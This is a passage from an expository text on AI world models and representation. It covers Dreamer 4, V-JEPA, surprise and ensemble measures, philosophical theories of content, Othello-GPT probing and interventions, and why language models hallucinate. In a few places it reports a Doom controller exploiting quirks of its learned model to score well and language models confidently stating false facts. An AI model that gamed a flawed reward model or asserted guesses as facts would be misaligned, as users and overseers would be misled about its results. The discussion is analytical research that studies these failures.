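According to *DreamTest* (2026), earlier versions of Dreamer estimate their internal state in two ways during training. The posterior uses the current observation, while the prior predicts the state without it. Training reduces the difference between the two, which is a prediction error. During imagination, the model uses only the prior, so it has no second estimate to compare it with and cannot detect or correct its own errors.

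*Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) uses "dreaming" to mean that a model's record of past frames includes its own predictions, not only true frames. A mistaken prediction then becomes part of the evidence for the next frame. In one comparison, fitting a longer record into the same amount of memory helped only agents that were not dreaming.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Training had three phases:

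1. One network learned to compress the video, and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The second network also learned to predict the human players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks.
3. A policy, the part that chooses actions, practised inside the model's predictions. The predicting network stayed fixed, and the rewards were predictions too.

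The agent did not play the real game until the final test of 1,000 one-hour games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. An agent based on a general vision-language model made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Hafner and colleagues report that no earlier agent had obtained a diamond without practising in the game, though experienced human players need about 20 minutes on average to get one.

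Several parts of the design limit the kind of exploitation that Ha and Schmidhuber found. A penalty keeps the policy close to the behaviour it learned from the recordings, where the model's predictions should be most reliable. The researchers trained the video predictions on ordinary stretches of play rather than selected successes, because a model trained mostly on successes will predict too many of them. They also prevented the current task from directly influencing the predictions, since the model might otherwise predict a diamond merely because the agent was looking for one.

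To test Dreamer 4's model, a person attempted 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. The best rival model allowed only 5, partly because it filled the scene with large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model still has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed. A person who knows Minecraft can see that this is wrong, but a policy that has practised only inside the model has no other version of the game to compare it with.

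### Predictions that leave out the pixels

Meta's V-JEPA systems also learn from video, but they predict the activations that an encoder network would produce for a hidden part of the video, rather than every pixel. The encoder can therefore leave out details that are hard to predict and seldom matter, such as the movement of individual leaves. However, if the encoder discards a detail, a change in that detail can't raise the prediction error. In the extreme case, an encoder that produced the same activations for every video would reduce the error to zero, so developers have to add safeguards against this.

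Researchers can test what a video-prediction model has learned about physics by showing it pairs of videos. In one video, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out on the other side. In the other, the ball never comes out, and nothing is there when the screen drops. The model gets the pair right if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%. The two videos need to be otherwise similar, because a possible scene full of blowing leaves may be harder to predict than a vanishing ball.

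The IntPhys 2 benchmark, which Meta researchers released in June 2025, tests models on principles such as object permanence and solidity. Most of the models they evaluated at the time scored near 50%, while people were right nearly every time. A world model can therefore produce convincing video without predicting that objects still exist when out of sight.

### When surprise reveals an error

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened, which is also the loss used in next-word prediction. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits. An event that the model gave a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one that it gave a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of about 3.3 bits.

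A model of a fair coin gives heads and tails 0.5 each, so its surprise is 1 bit on every flip. The model is correct, and no other model could do better on average. Now take a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and a model that gives heads 0.9. The model's surprise is 0.15 bits for heads and 3.32 bits for tails, so its average is

0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 3.32 ≈ 0.79 bits

The wrong model has lower surprise than the correct one because its coin is easier to predict. An agent that treated high surprise as a sign of error would therefore revise the correct model instead of the wrong one. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest rewarding an agent for reaching places where its model predicts badly, so that it collects useful new data. But an agent with that reward might also keep flipping a fair coin forever, because it can never predict the outcome reliably.

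A better test compares a model's average surprise with what that average would be if the model's predictions were correct. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, as the model predicts, the average would be 0.47 bits. The actual average is 0.79 bits, which shows that something is wrong with the model. The model predicts about 10 tails in 100 flips, but about 20 occur.

This test can fail as well, as the third row below shows.

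| Chance of heads | Model's probability for heads | Average surprise | Surprise the model expects | Lowest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.79 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 80% | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |

In the third row, the model treats a biased coin as fair. It expects 1 bit of surprise on every flip and gets exactly that, whether the coin lands heads or tails. The agent could detect the mistake by counting heads, but not by measuring its surprise. To be sure that its model was as good as possible, an agent would need to know the last column, which depends on the true probabilities it is trying to learn.

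### What disagreement between models measures

A single model's prediction error doesn't distinguish real randomness from a lack of knowledge, but an ensemble can help. Researchers train several models on the same task, usually from different random starting weights or on different samples of the data, and compare their predictions. The models should agree where the data determine the answer and differ where the data are sparse.

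Suppose two models predict the next coin flip. Their disagreement is the uncertainty of their average prediction minus the average of their individual uncertainties. If both give heads a probability of 0.5, both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. If one gives heads 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average prediction is still 0.5, with an uncertainty of 1 bit, but each model's own uncertainty is only 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. More flips would show which of these two models is closer to the truth, whereas the models in the first case may already be right.

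Disagreement among several models could have revealed when Ha and Schmidhuber's controller was exploiting one model's errors. A movement that extinguishes fireballs in one model because of a quirk in its weights may well not do so in nine others. The designers could then subtract the disagreement from the reward to discourage such movements. Ha and Schmidhuber mention that earlier systems with uncertainty estimates had reduced such exploitation but not eliminated it.

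But two models can agree and both be wrong, as when both give 0.9 for the 80% coin. Models in an ensemble usually have the same design, the same inputs and much of the same data, so they can make the same mistake, just as the robot's 15 candidate bodies all relied on the assumption that the floor was level.

### Blind spots that look like noise

*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) studies agents with a "blind spot", something they need to know but cannot observe. The researchers simulated an agent that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones on a grid of 100 squares. The agent registered how far away an object was but not its colour, and it acted as if every object were green. It also moved at random 10% of the time.

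A separate program then estimated what caused the agent's mistakes. It received the true state of the grid, each of the agent's actions, and information about which actions were right. For each possible combination of blind spot and noise level, it calculated how probable the agent's actions would be and updated the probability of that combination by Bayes' rule. After 100 actions, it gave a probability of 70% to the correct answer, that the agent could observe everything except colour. Its estimate of the noise level was worse, favouring 40% over the true 10%.

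The program also made the opposite error. When the researchers made the agent noisier but fixed the program's estimate of noise at 1%, the program misjudged the blind spots because it had no other way to explain random slips.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues repeated the study with people who memorised recipes and prepared dishes in a mock kitchen where nothing distinguished the salt from the sugar. People confused the two in about 7% of all actions and made other mistakes in about 17%. The program identified the exact pair of unobservable ingredients about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. They acknowledge that a consistent blind spot with little noise can be hard to distinguish from heavy noise with no blind spot.

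Their program could separate the two only because it knew the colours. The experiment did not test whether an agent can diagnose its own blind spot, but the coin example suggests why this would be harder. A colour-blind agent might learn from experience on a grid where half the objects are green and half are red. It would soon stop assuming that everything is green and give each object a 0.5 chance of being good. Half of them are good, so the prediction would be perfectly calibrated, and the agent's surprise would be 1 bit every time, as it expects. Ten such agents learning separately would all settle on 0.5, so they would not disagree, and more experience would only confirm the estimate.

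An agent that could see colour would not be surprised in the same situation. The colour-blind agent treats a fact about each object as chance, and nothing in its own records distinguishes this from a fair coin. (Even a coin flip may be predictable to someone who can measure how the thumb moves.) The fault is that the agent has one internal state for two situations that call for different actions, although its prediction of 0.5 isn't, strictly speaking, false.

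The agent could discover the gap if colour also affected something it could observe. If green objects tended to come in runs, a good result would make the next object more likely to be good, and an agent with a memory could notice that its errors were not random. It could then reasonably infer that something was hidden from it, even if it never found out that this was colour.

*What does it mean to represent?* (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022) bases representation on this kind of inference. On this view, to represent something as salt is to assume that it has properties not currently observed. White grains on a table should taste salty, and they should not catch fire or go mouldy. The paper's simulated circuit has two kinds of error unit, one for an expected property that is missing and one for a property that should not be there. A cook in the mock kitchen who tasted sugar in the salt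 dish would trigger both. The colour-blind agent cannot make a comparable check before it commits itself.

Outside help can compensate for a missing feature. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Shah and colleagues (2018) used demonstrations and corrections from an "oracle", a person or system that knows the right action, to train a model that predicts where an agent's blind spots lie. The agent could then ask the oracle for help in those situations and avoid mistakes, even though its inputs still lacked the feature.

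### Is a world model like a map?

Theories of the predictive brain, also known as predictive processing, attribute something like a world model to people, a generative model that predicts sensory signals from their likely causes. Paweł Gładziejewski, whose account of coherence came up in connection with the robot, argues that such a model is a real representation because it does the same work as a road map. He sets four conditions:

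1. Relations between parts of the model mirror relations between things in the world, and success depends on how well they do.
2. The model guides action.
3. It can do so when the things it represents are absent, as a map of Tokyo can help someone in Europe plan a trip.
4. Its user can detect that it is wrong.

A traveller discovers a bad map by getting lost, so the fourth condition doesn't require anyone to compare the map with the city from above. Similarly, someone who mistakes a live tiger for a plush toy and tries to hug it will get a large prediction error. But the traveller can't tell from getting lost alone whether the map is wrong or they have misjudged where they are on it. Gładziejewski holds that a predictive system can respond to either possibility, by changing the model or by keeping the model and changing its current interpretation.

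Some objections concern the first condition, resemblance. For example, a key has to match the shape of a lock, but nobody thinks the key represents the lock. Gładziejewski answers that a representation has to meet all four conditions, and a key fails the one on error detection. Windridge's mirror-image map raises a harder problem. All its predictions would come true, so neither resemblance nor error detection would settle which way round it represents the room.

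Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya object that inferring causes from sensory signals is not enough. In their example, an agent only ever sees a red ball or a green ball and has to infer which one is in front of it. Even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly, "ball A" is just a label for redness. The agent assumes nothing about the ball's hidden properties, so it could never discover that it was wrong.

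Dreamer 4 meets the third of Gładziejewski's conditions more fully than most animals could, because its policy practises for long periods inside the model, without the game running. It meets the second because the policy acts on the model's internal states. The evidence for the first is indirect. A person completed 14 tasks inside the model, which shows that the predicted video behaves like Minecraft over several seconds, but not which internal relations mirror which parts of the game.

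The comparison fails on the fourth condition. The training procedure measured prediction errors while the model was learning from recordings. The policy then practised without new observations, and none of the three phases uses prediction errors from the real game to revise the model. The agent therefore uses its map most freely in the phase when nothing can show that the map is wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber's repeated cycle of play and retraining would come closer to Gładziejewski's traveller, because failures in the real game would change the map.

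### Content as the direction of correction

Accounts that derive content from past selection did not clearly determine what the X-ray classifier's hidden neuron represents. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) derives content from the future instead. He starts from a dilemma for Dretske. Requiring a perfect correlation during learning makes content definite but rules out the mistakes that learners make, while allowing a looser correlation permits those mistakes but brings back the disjunction problem.

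On Buckner's theory, a state represents whatever property of the agent's environment it would come to track better if the agent revised it in response to errors. His three-year-old daughter called the first tiger she saw a big kitty. Her state responded to both cats and tigers, and she had never been better at telling them apart. But with more experience she would very probably exclude tigers, so the state already meant *cat* and she was wrong about the tiger.

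Buckner explains the mechanism with a model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. In the model, a network predicts its next inputs through a hidden layer with fewer units than the input layer. Because the network can't memorise everything, it has to group inputs that predict the same things and separate those that predict different things. Over time it learns groupings that keep prediction error low, and in many environments these correspond to real kinds of thing.

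Each correction uses only present information, so the theory does not need a signal from the future. An animal that mistakes a decoy for a duck expects it to quack. When the decoy doesn't quack, the animal can give more weight to quacking and less to appearance in identifying ducks. A revision can be wrong, but one that makes the animal worse at identifying ducks will lead to more errors and, if learning works properly, will not last.

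An experiment with ravens shows how the theory could settle a disagreement about what a mental state represents. Ravens guard their hidden food more carefully when another raven can see them, but sceptics argued that they respond only to the direction of the other bird's gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner first taught ravens to spy on hidden food through a peephole. Later the ravens hid food near an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They hid it as if a bird were watching, though there was no gaze to respond to. Buckner concludes that the state behind this behaviour had represented *seeing* all along, because the ravens could extend it to a new cue, but some sceptics remain unconvinced.

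Bielecka and Miłkowski require only that a system can detect its errors. Buckner also requires that it be disposed to revise the representation so that the error becomes less likely. On his account, a frog that never stops snapping at pellets does not have the richer content *fly*, though it may have some simpler kind of content.

Under Buckner's theory, what the Doom agent's internal states represent would depend on whether the agent can keep learning. Suppose a state of its memory network roughly tracks approaching fireballs but also responds to harmless flashes. If the agent keeps playing the real game and the network keeps learning, prediction errors should make the state track fireballs better, so its content is *fireball*. If the researchers stop training, the same weights produce the same activations, but the network can no longer improve. Buckner denies the richer content to agents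 that cannot revise their representations, so the state would not mean *fireball*.

He could reply that the researchers and the network together form a system that can revise. But then the corrections belong to the larger system, which is the difficulty that gradient descent raised for Bickhard. A more defensible reading is that forward-looking content belongs to agents that keep learning from their own predictions. On that reading, Dreamer 4 would have lost such content when its model stopped changing.

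Continued learning in imagination doesn't help, because it may go in the wrong direction. The Doom controller improved steadily by its own measure, but each improvement made it rely more on the false parts of the model. Buckner's theory therefore has to count only corrections from the environment.

The colour-blind agent can't come to represent *green* either, since none of its inputs distinguishes green from red. If green objects came in runs, it could learn from its errors to form a state meaning "probably good, like the last one", which would track colour imperfectly. Without an indirect sign of colour like this, no revision could reduce its prediction error, and its state would still represent only *object*, however many red objects it collected.

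## Othello-GPT and the board position inside a network trained on moves

Unlike Dreamer 4's model, which learned from video of the game it had to predict, the small language model Othello-GPT learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built it to find out whether a network that predicts sequences well has memorised surface patterns or tracks the process that produces the sequences. Othello suits this question because the moves and rules determine the board position after every move, so researchers can compare the true position with the network's internal state.

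In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves records where each player put a disc but not which discs then changed colour.

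Othello-GPT has eight layers and represents each move with 512 activations per layer. It learned by ordinary next-token prediction, with one token for each of the 60 squares that players can choose. A program generated 20 million training games by picking legal moves at random, so the network could learn which moves were legal but not strategy. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second version, trained on championship games between people, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

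Memorised games can't explain these results. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another network without any of the games that begin with one of them. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Reading the board with a probe

To find out whether the activations contain the state of a square such as D5, researchers run the network on many games and record the 512 activations in one layer after each move. They use the rules to work out whether D5 was black, white or empty each time. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each of these three answers and chooses the answer with the highest sum. Gradient descent adjusts the probe's weights so that its answers match the true ones, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then test the probe on games they did not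 use to train it.

Li and colleagues' linear probes were wrong about more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for probes of an untrained network. Probes with a layer of hidden neurons were wrong about only 1.7% at the seventh layer. But such a probe can do calculations of its own, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, rather than the network, computed the board. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of squares in an untrained network, which counts against this explanation, although training might also have made the list of moves easier for a probe to use.

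Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg largely removed the doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Answers it chooses from | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
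| With hidden neurons | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The choice of labels matters because a linear probe can add features but cannot multiply them. Let m be +1 if the disc on D5 is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t is +1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of m and t separates the black cases from the white ones. The 75% in the first row is about what a probe would score if it classified every empty square correctly, roughly half of all squares over a game, and assigned colours at random to the rest.

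Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. People describe discs as black or white because that is how they look. The legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful for predicting them.

### Changing a square inside the network

A probe can't show whether Othello-GPT uses the colour of D5 to predict moves, so Li and colleagues tested this with an intervention:

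1. They ran the network on part of a game and chose a square, for example one with a white disc.
2. At the fourth layer, they calculated how each activation affected the probe's answer for that square, and used gradient descent to change the activations until the probe's answer was "black".
3. They ran the next layer and repeated the edit there, continuing to the last layer.
4. They compared the predicted moves with the moves that would be legal if the disc really were black.

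Editing a single layer was unlikely to be enough, because later layers also use the activations for earlier moves, which the edit does not change.

The score was the number of illegal moves included in the predictions plus the number of legal moves left out. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions had an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On altered boards that no legal game could reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never been trained on a game leading to such a board, so it couldn't have memorised what came next.

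Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with a single vector addition. Each answer of their linear probe corresponds to a direction, which is a list of 512 numbers. Adding a multiple of the "mine" direction for D5 to the activations changes an opponent's disc on D5 into the player's own in the network's representation of the board. This reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc and reduced the error from 2.73 to 0.02.

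*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) repeated and extended these results by training networks on mixtures of Othello and games with altered rules. Linear probes recovered the board in each game, and the directions from one game's probe could edit the other game's board nearly as well as its own. In another mixture, half the games used scrambled names for the squares. The network learned the same board under both sets of names, since a single rotation of the activations made the two sets of directions almost identical (a similarity of 0.98, against 0.68 for random directions).

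Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that a simple mapping could closely align one model's activations with another's. They consider this stronger evidence of an internal board than probes provide. It seems to me weaker evidence that the models track the colours of individual squares, because models trained on the same games might arrange the moves in similar ways without tracking which discs had flipped.

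### Harding's criteria and a square with the wrong colour

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as components that different theories of content can adopt.

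Othello-GPT's activations meet the information criterion for the state of square D5, because a linear probe can recover that state in games not used to train the probe.

Harding tests whether a system uses the information about a property with an intervention called "ablate", which removes that information and leaves the activations otherwise unchanged. If the system then does worse at its task, it was using the information. The Othello edits provide more detailed evidence, because they replace one colour with another and the predictions change to match.

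*Misrepresentation.* For Harding, a representation is incorrect if it leads the rest of the system to process an input as though it had a property that it lacks. For example, a game opens with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. If the network still codes D5 as white when White is about to move, and the rest of the network processes the game as though D5 were white, the representation is incorrect.

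| Board | Code for D5, with White to move | Legal moves for White |
|---|---|---|
| True board | Yours | C4, C6, E6 |
| Board coded in the network | Mine | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

Since the training games consisted of random legal moves, a network with the right board should give each of the three legal moves a probability of about one third. With the wrong board, even if its later layers worked correctly, it would give each of five moves one fifth. Three of these are illegal, so 60% of the probability would go to illegal moves, and C6, which is legal, would receive almost none.

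An experimenter could test this diagnosis by adding the "yours" direction for D5, an intervention of the kind Harding calls "correct". If the predictions change to C4, C6 and E6, the network had represented D5 wrongly. If they don't, the probe may have misread the network, or the later layers may be using the board incorrectly. Even a probe with 99.6% accuracy disagrees with the true board on about 0.26 squares per position (64 × 0.004), or about one square in every four positions. The accuracy figure alone doesn't show how many of these disagreements are errors in the network and how many are in the probe.

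Harding also allows for errors caused by an uncooperative environment rather than a fault in the system. In one of the games in *MetaOthello*, only the two end discs of a trapped line change colour. If a player traps three discs, ordinary Othello flips the middle one and this game does not. The same moves can therefore lead to different boards, and for a while both may be possible. A network trained on both games might code the middle disc as flipped when the game in progress leaves it unchanged. Harding notes that theorists such as Neander usually deny that cases like this are misrepresentations, because the system responded to its input as it should.

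The usual theories of content may need changes to fit trained networks. The abstract of a 2026 talk, *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that most networks have no direct causal contact with the world and learn from texts and photos that people made. Their states might then represent only human representations. This worry is weaker for Othello-GPT, because the rules and the moves together determine the position exactly. But nobody played the 20 million random games on a physical board, so if the internal state represents anything, it represents an abstract position defined by the rules.

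### Matching a network to a program

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives a general condition for claiming that a network carries out a particular computation. First, describe the computation as a program with variables. In Othello these could be the states of the 64 squares and whose turn it is, with a rule that derives the legal moves. Next, specify a translation from activations to values of these variables. The network implements the program if the following holds for a suitable set of edits:

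translation of (edited network's run) = run of (program with the matching edit)

For example, changing D5 from "yours" to "mine" inside the network should produce the same predicted moves as changing D5 in the program. An arbitrary edit could produce activations that never occur in a real game. An interchange intervention can avoid this by copying part of the activations from the network's run on a different input. To change D5, researchers could copy the part that encodes D5 from another game in which White is about to move and D5 is white.

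On this account, the network in the worked example misrepresents D5. The state counts as "D5 is mine" because of what it does across many positions, so it keeps this content when D5 belongs to the opponent. A program with D5 set to the wrong colour would output B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5, as the network does. The network therefore still matches the program in how it finds legal moves, but not in how it updates the board. If the network had coded D5 correctly and still predicted the wrong moves, the fault would be in how it used the board, and correcting D5 would not help.

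The method's weakness is that researchers choose the translation. The more freedom they have, the more easily they can find some program, and a set of representations to go with it, that the network appears to implement. Linear probes limit this freedom by allowing only weighted sums.

### Good predictions from an incoherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) question whether accurate predictions and probes are enough to show that a network has a coherent model of its subject. They prove that a network with perfect next-token predictions has recovered all the rules, but a network with nearly perfect predictions may have recovered almost none of them.

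Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, in which play continues until the board is full. Suppose each column has room for 1,000 discs. A network that ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of one seventh will predict only legal moves until a column fills up, so its predictions are valid for more than 99% of positions. To detect this failure, a test has to check sequences of more than one move. If column 1 holds 999 discs on one board and 998 on another, both boards allow another disc there, but only the second allows two more.

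Vafa and colleagues turn this idea into two tests. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after different sequences that lead to the same state. For example, if two taxi routes end at the same corner, the same turns must be available after both. The distinction test checks whether, for sequences that lead to different states, the network finds the continuations that are possible from one state but not the other.

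Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which had 4,580 intersections in their data. The networks' next turns were valid nearly 100% of the time, they usually found the shortest route, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's location. Yet the map that the researchers reconstructed from the predictions had streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When the researchers added detours, the networks' route planning broke down.

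For Othello, the result depended on the training data. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that, in work by Vafa and colleagues, the network trained on championship games might predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of this network's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these faults. Random play covers many more positions than the narrow range strong players reach, which would make a network more likely to learn the general rule.

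Yuan and Søgaard found another sign that success on single moves can be misleading. After training on all the random games, their models made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time when predicting one move, but 2.8% to 6.2% of the time when producing two in succession. If the second move were as reliable as the first, the rate would be at most about 0.2%. The original Othello-GPT may not have this weakness. When Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games, 885 were legal throughout. If it had failed on 2.8% of move pairs, fewer than half of the games would have been legal.

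### Fractured representations

Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, object to the common assumption that a network's internal representations improve along with its performance. They hypothesise that gradient descent tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. A fractured representation splits information that belongs together into separate, redundant pieces, while an entangled one lets behaviours that should be independent affect each other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that two networks could give the same answers on ordinary inputs but respond differently to interventions, so testing those answers would not reveal the difference.

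The evidence is mostly against Othello-GPT having a fractured representation of the board. A fractured network might, for instance, code D5 one way during openings and another way near the end of the game, so that editing one code would leave the other unchanged. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested for spare copies of the board. The researchers trained a linear probe to 99.4% accuracy, deleted the directions it used from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe scored 33%, the same as guessing among three answers. This rules out a second linear copy in that layer, but not a copy in some other form.

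The codes for different squares also share some structure. Earlier probes learned each combination of square and colour separately, whereas *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as distinct concepts. Cao and colleagues trained a probe of this kind with 57.6% as many parameters as the ordinary one, and it was 99.2% accurate, compared with 99.4% for the ordinary probe.

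The way the network gets from the moves to its predictions further supports Kumar and colleagues. Nanda and colleagues expected it to work out the board in earlier layers and the legal moves in later ones. From about the thirtieth move, however, the correct moves often appeared in earlier layers than the complete board, and the board became less accurate towards the end of the game. The network may have a simpler method for late positions, when most of the remaining empty squares are likely to be legal moves. It still used the board in the second half of the game, because edits to the board there reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. Othello-GPT therefore seems to store one board but to have more than one way of predicting moves.

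### Can the network find the wrong square?

An experimenter who knows the moves and the rules can detect the error at D5 by comparing the true board with the probe's answer. In training, the error shows up only in the loss on the next move. If White plays C6, the loss is very high, because the network gave that move almost no probability. If White plays C4, the loss is −ln(1/5) ≈ 1.61, compared with −ln(1/3) ≈ 1.10 for a network with the right board. Neither loss shows that the error is at D5. If a miscoded square doesn't change which moves are legal, as may happen late in the game, the loss doesn't reflect the error.

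After training, the network still receives each new move as input, and these moves could provide evidence about whether its coded board is correct. Suppose the network codes D5 as white when the disc there is black. White plays C4, which turns D4 white, and Black replies with D3. That move is legal only because it traps D4 between D3 and D5, so it would be illegal on the network's board. A system that compared the move with its board, and assumed that the players follow the rules, could infer that D5 is black.

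Cao and colleagues found that a conflict between a move and the board leaves traces in the activations. They replaced single moves in recorded games with illegal ones and trained a linear probe to tell legal from illegal moves. Its AUC, the measure used for the X-ray classifiers, was 0.94. They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next, compares this with the usual shift in 2,000 legal games, and checks for an unusual change over the surrounding moves. Its AUC was 0.68, or about 0.75 after another network had converted the activations into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

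A legal move that conflicts with a miscoded board might leave a similar trace, since in both cases the move doesn't match the position coded in the network. Cao and colleagues didn't test this. Their probe and detector are also external to the network, and they didn't determine whether the traces have any causal effect.

The nearest thing to self-correction appears in an appendix to Li and colleagues' paper. After they flipped a disc at the fifth layer in one game, the sixth layer restored its original colour. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the network stopped restoring the colour. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers to change the predictions, and they mention self-repair as one possible reason. But the later layers could restore the disc by copying information from activations that the researchers had not edited. The same process might also bring back an error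 that a researcher had corrected.

An error can also disappear without anything detecting it. If White had played C6 instead of C4, the move would have trapped D5 and turned it white, the colour the network had already assigned it. None of the Othello experiments demonstrates detection. To do so, researchers would have to start with a square that the network itself had miscoded, supply a move such as D3 that conflicts with the error, and find that the network recoded the square because of the conflict.

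## Language models that state false facts

Othello-GPT could track every square because the moves and the rules determine the board. Many facts can't be worked out this way. A person's name doesn't determine their birthday, for example, so a language model can't work out the date if it hasn't learned it from its training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

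Researchers call a plausible falsehood of this kind a hallucination, although it has little in common with seeing things that aren't there.

### How prediction stores facts

A language model holds facts in its weights rather than in a list it can consult. Whenever the training text continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", gradient descent adjusts the weights to make "Paris" more probable in that position. The model uses the same weights for every other sentence, so it is most likely to retain a fact that the text repeats or that follows from a pattern. A birthday mentioned in a single obituary changes the weights only once, so the model is less likely to retain it than a capital, which comes up constantly.

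The model learns from thousands of other birthdays that a date follows "was born on". If it has learned nothing about a particular person's birthday, its best prediction gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, for a loss of −ln(1/365) ≈ 5.9. If it instead gave 90% of the probability to "a date I don't know" and divided the rest evenly among the dates, the loss would rise to −ln(0.1/365) ≈ 8.2, because the training text contains a date at that point. Prediction training therefore penalises the model for saying that it doesn't know wherever the text supplies an answer.

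Equal probabilities for all 365 dates accurately express ignorance. But to produce text, a program samples one date from them, and the sentence is equally fluent whether that date is true or false. In the imagined Doom game, sampling could similarly remove fireballs that the memory network had predicted. So a model can output a false date without having an internal state that misrepresents anything.

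### Why calibrated prediction leads to errors

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even if its training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues generalise the argument by comparing writing a valid statement with recognising one. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. To use a language model as the classifier, they count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

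error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and the total that the training distribution gives them.

For the unknown birthday, one date is valid and the other 364 are errors. The model assigns every date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies them all as errors. It is right about the random errors and wrong about the valid statements, so its misclassification rate is one half. It classifies nothing as valid, so δ is zero. The theorem then requires an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, which is almost exactly the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

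A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but its calibration error δ would then be large, because the training text usually contains answers. Prediction training tends to keep δ small, because when δ is large the model can lower its loss just by rescaling the probabilities of the statements used to compute δ. The theorem therefore allows models that don't hallucinate, but they must be miscalibrated as predictors of text.

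Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many errors to expect on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations that have occurred only once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new. If many birthdays appear only once in the text, many others probably don't appear at all.

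Other errors occur because models receive text as tokens instead of letters. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The question contains the information needed to answer it, but the model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K".

### Why guessing survives later training

After prediction training, developers train a model further to answer questions, often with rewards. This stage should teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this by giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

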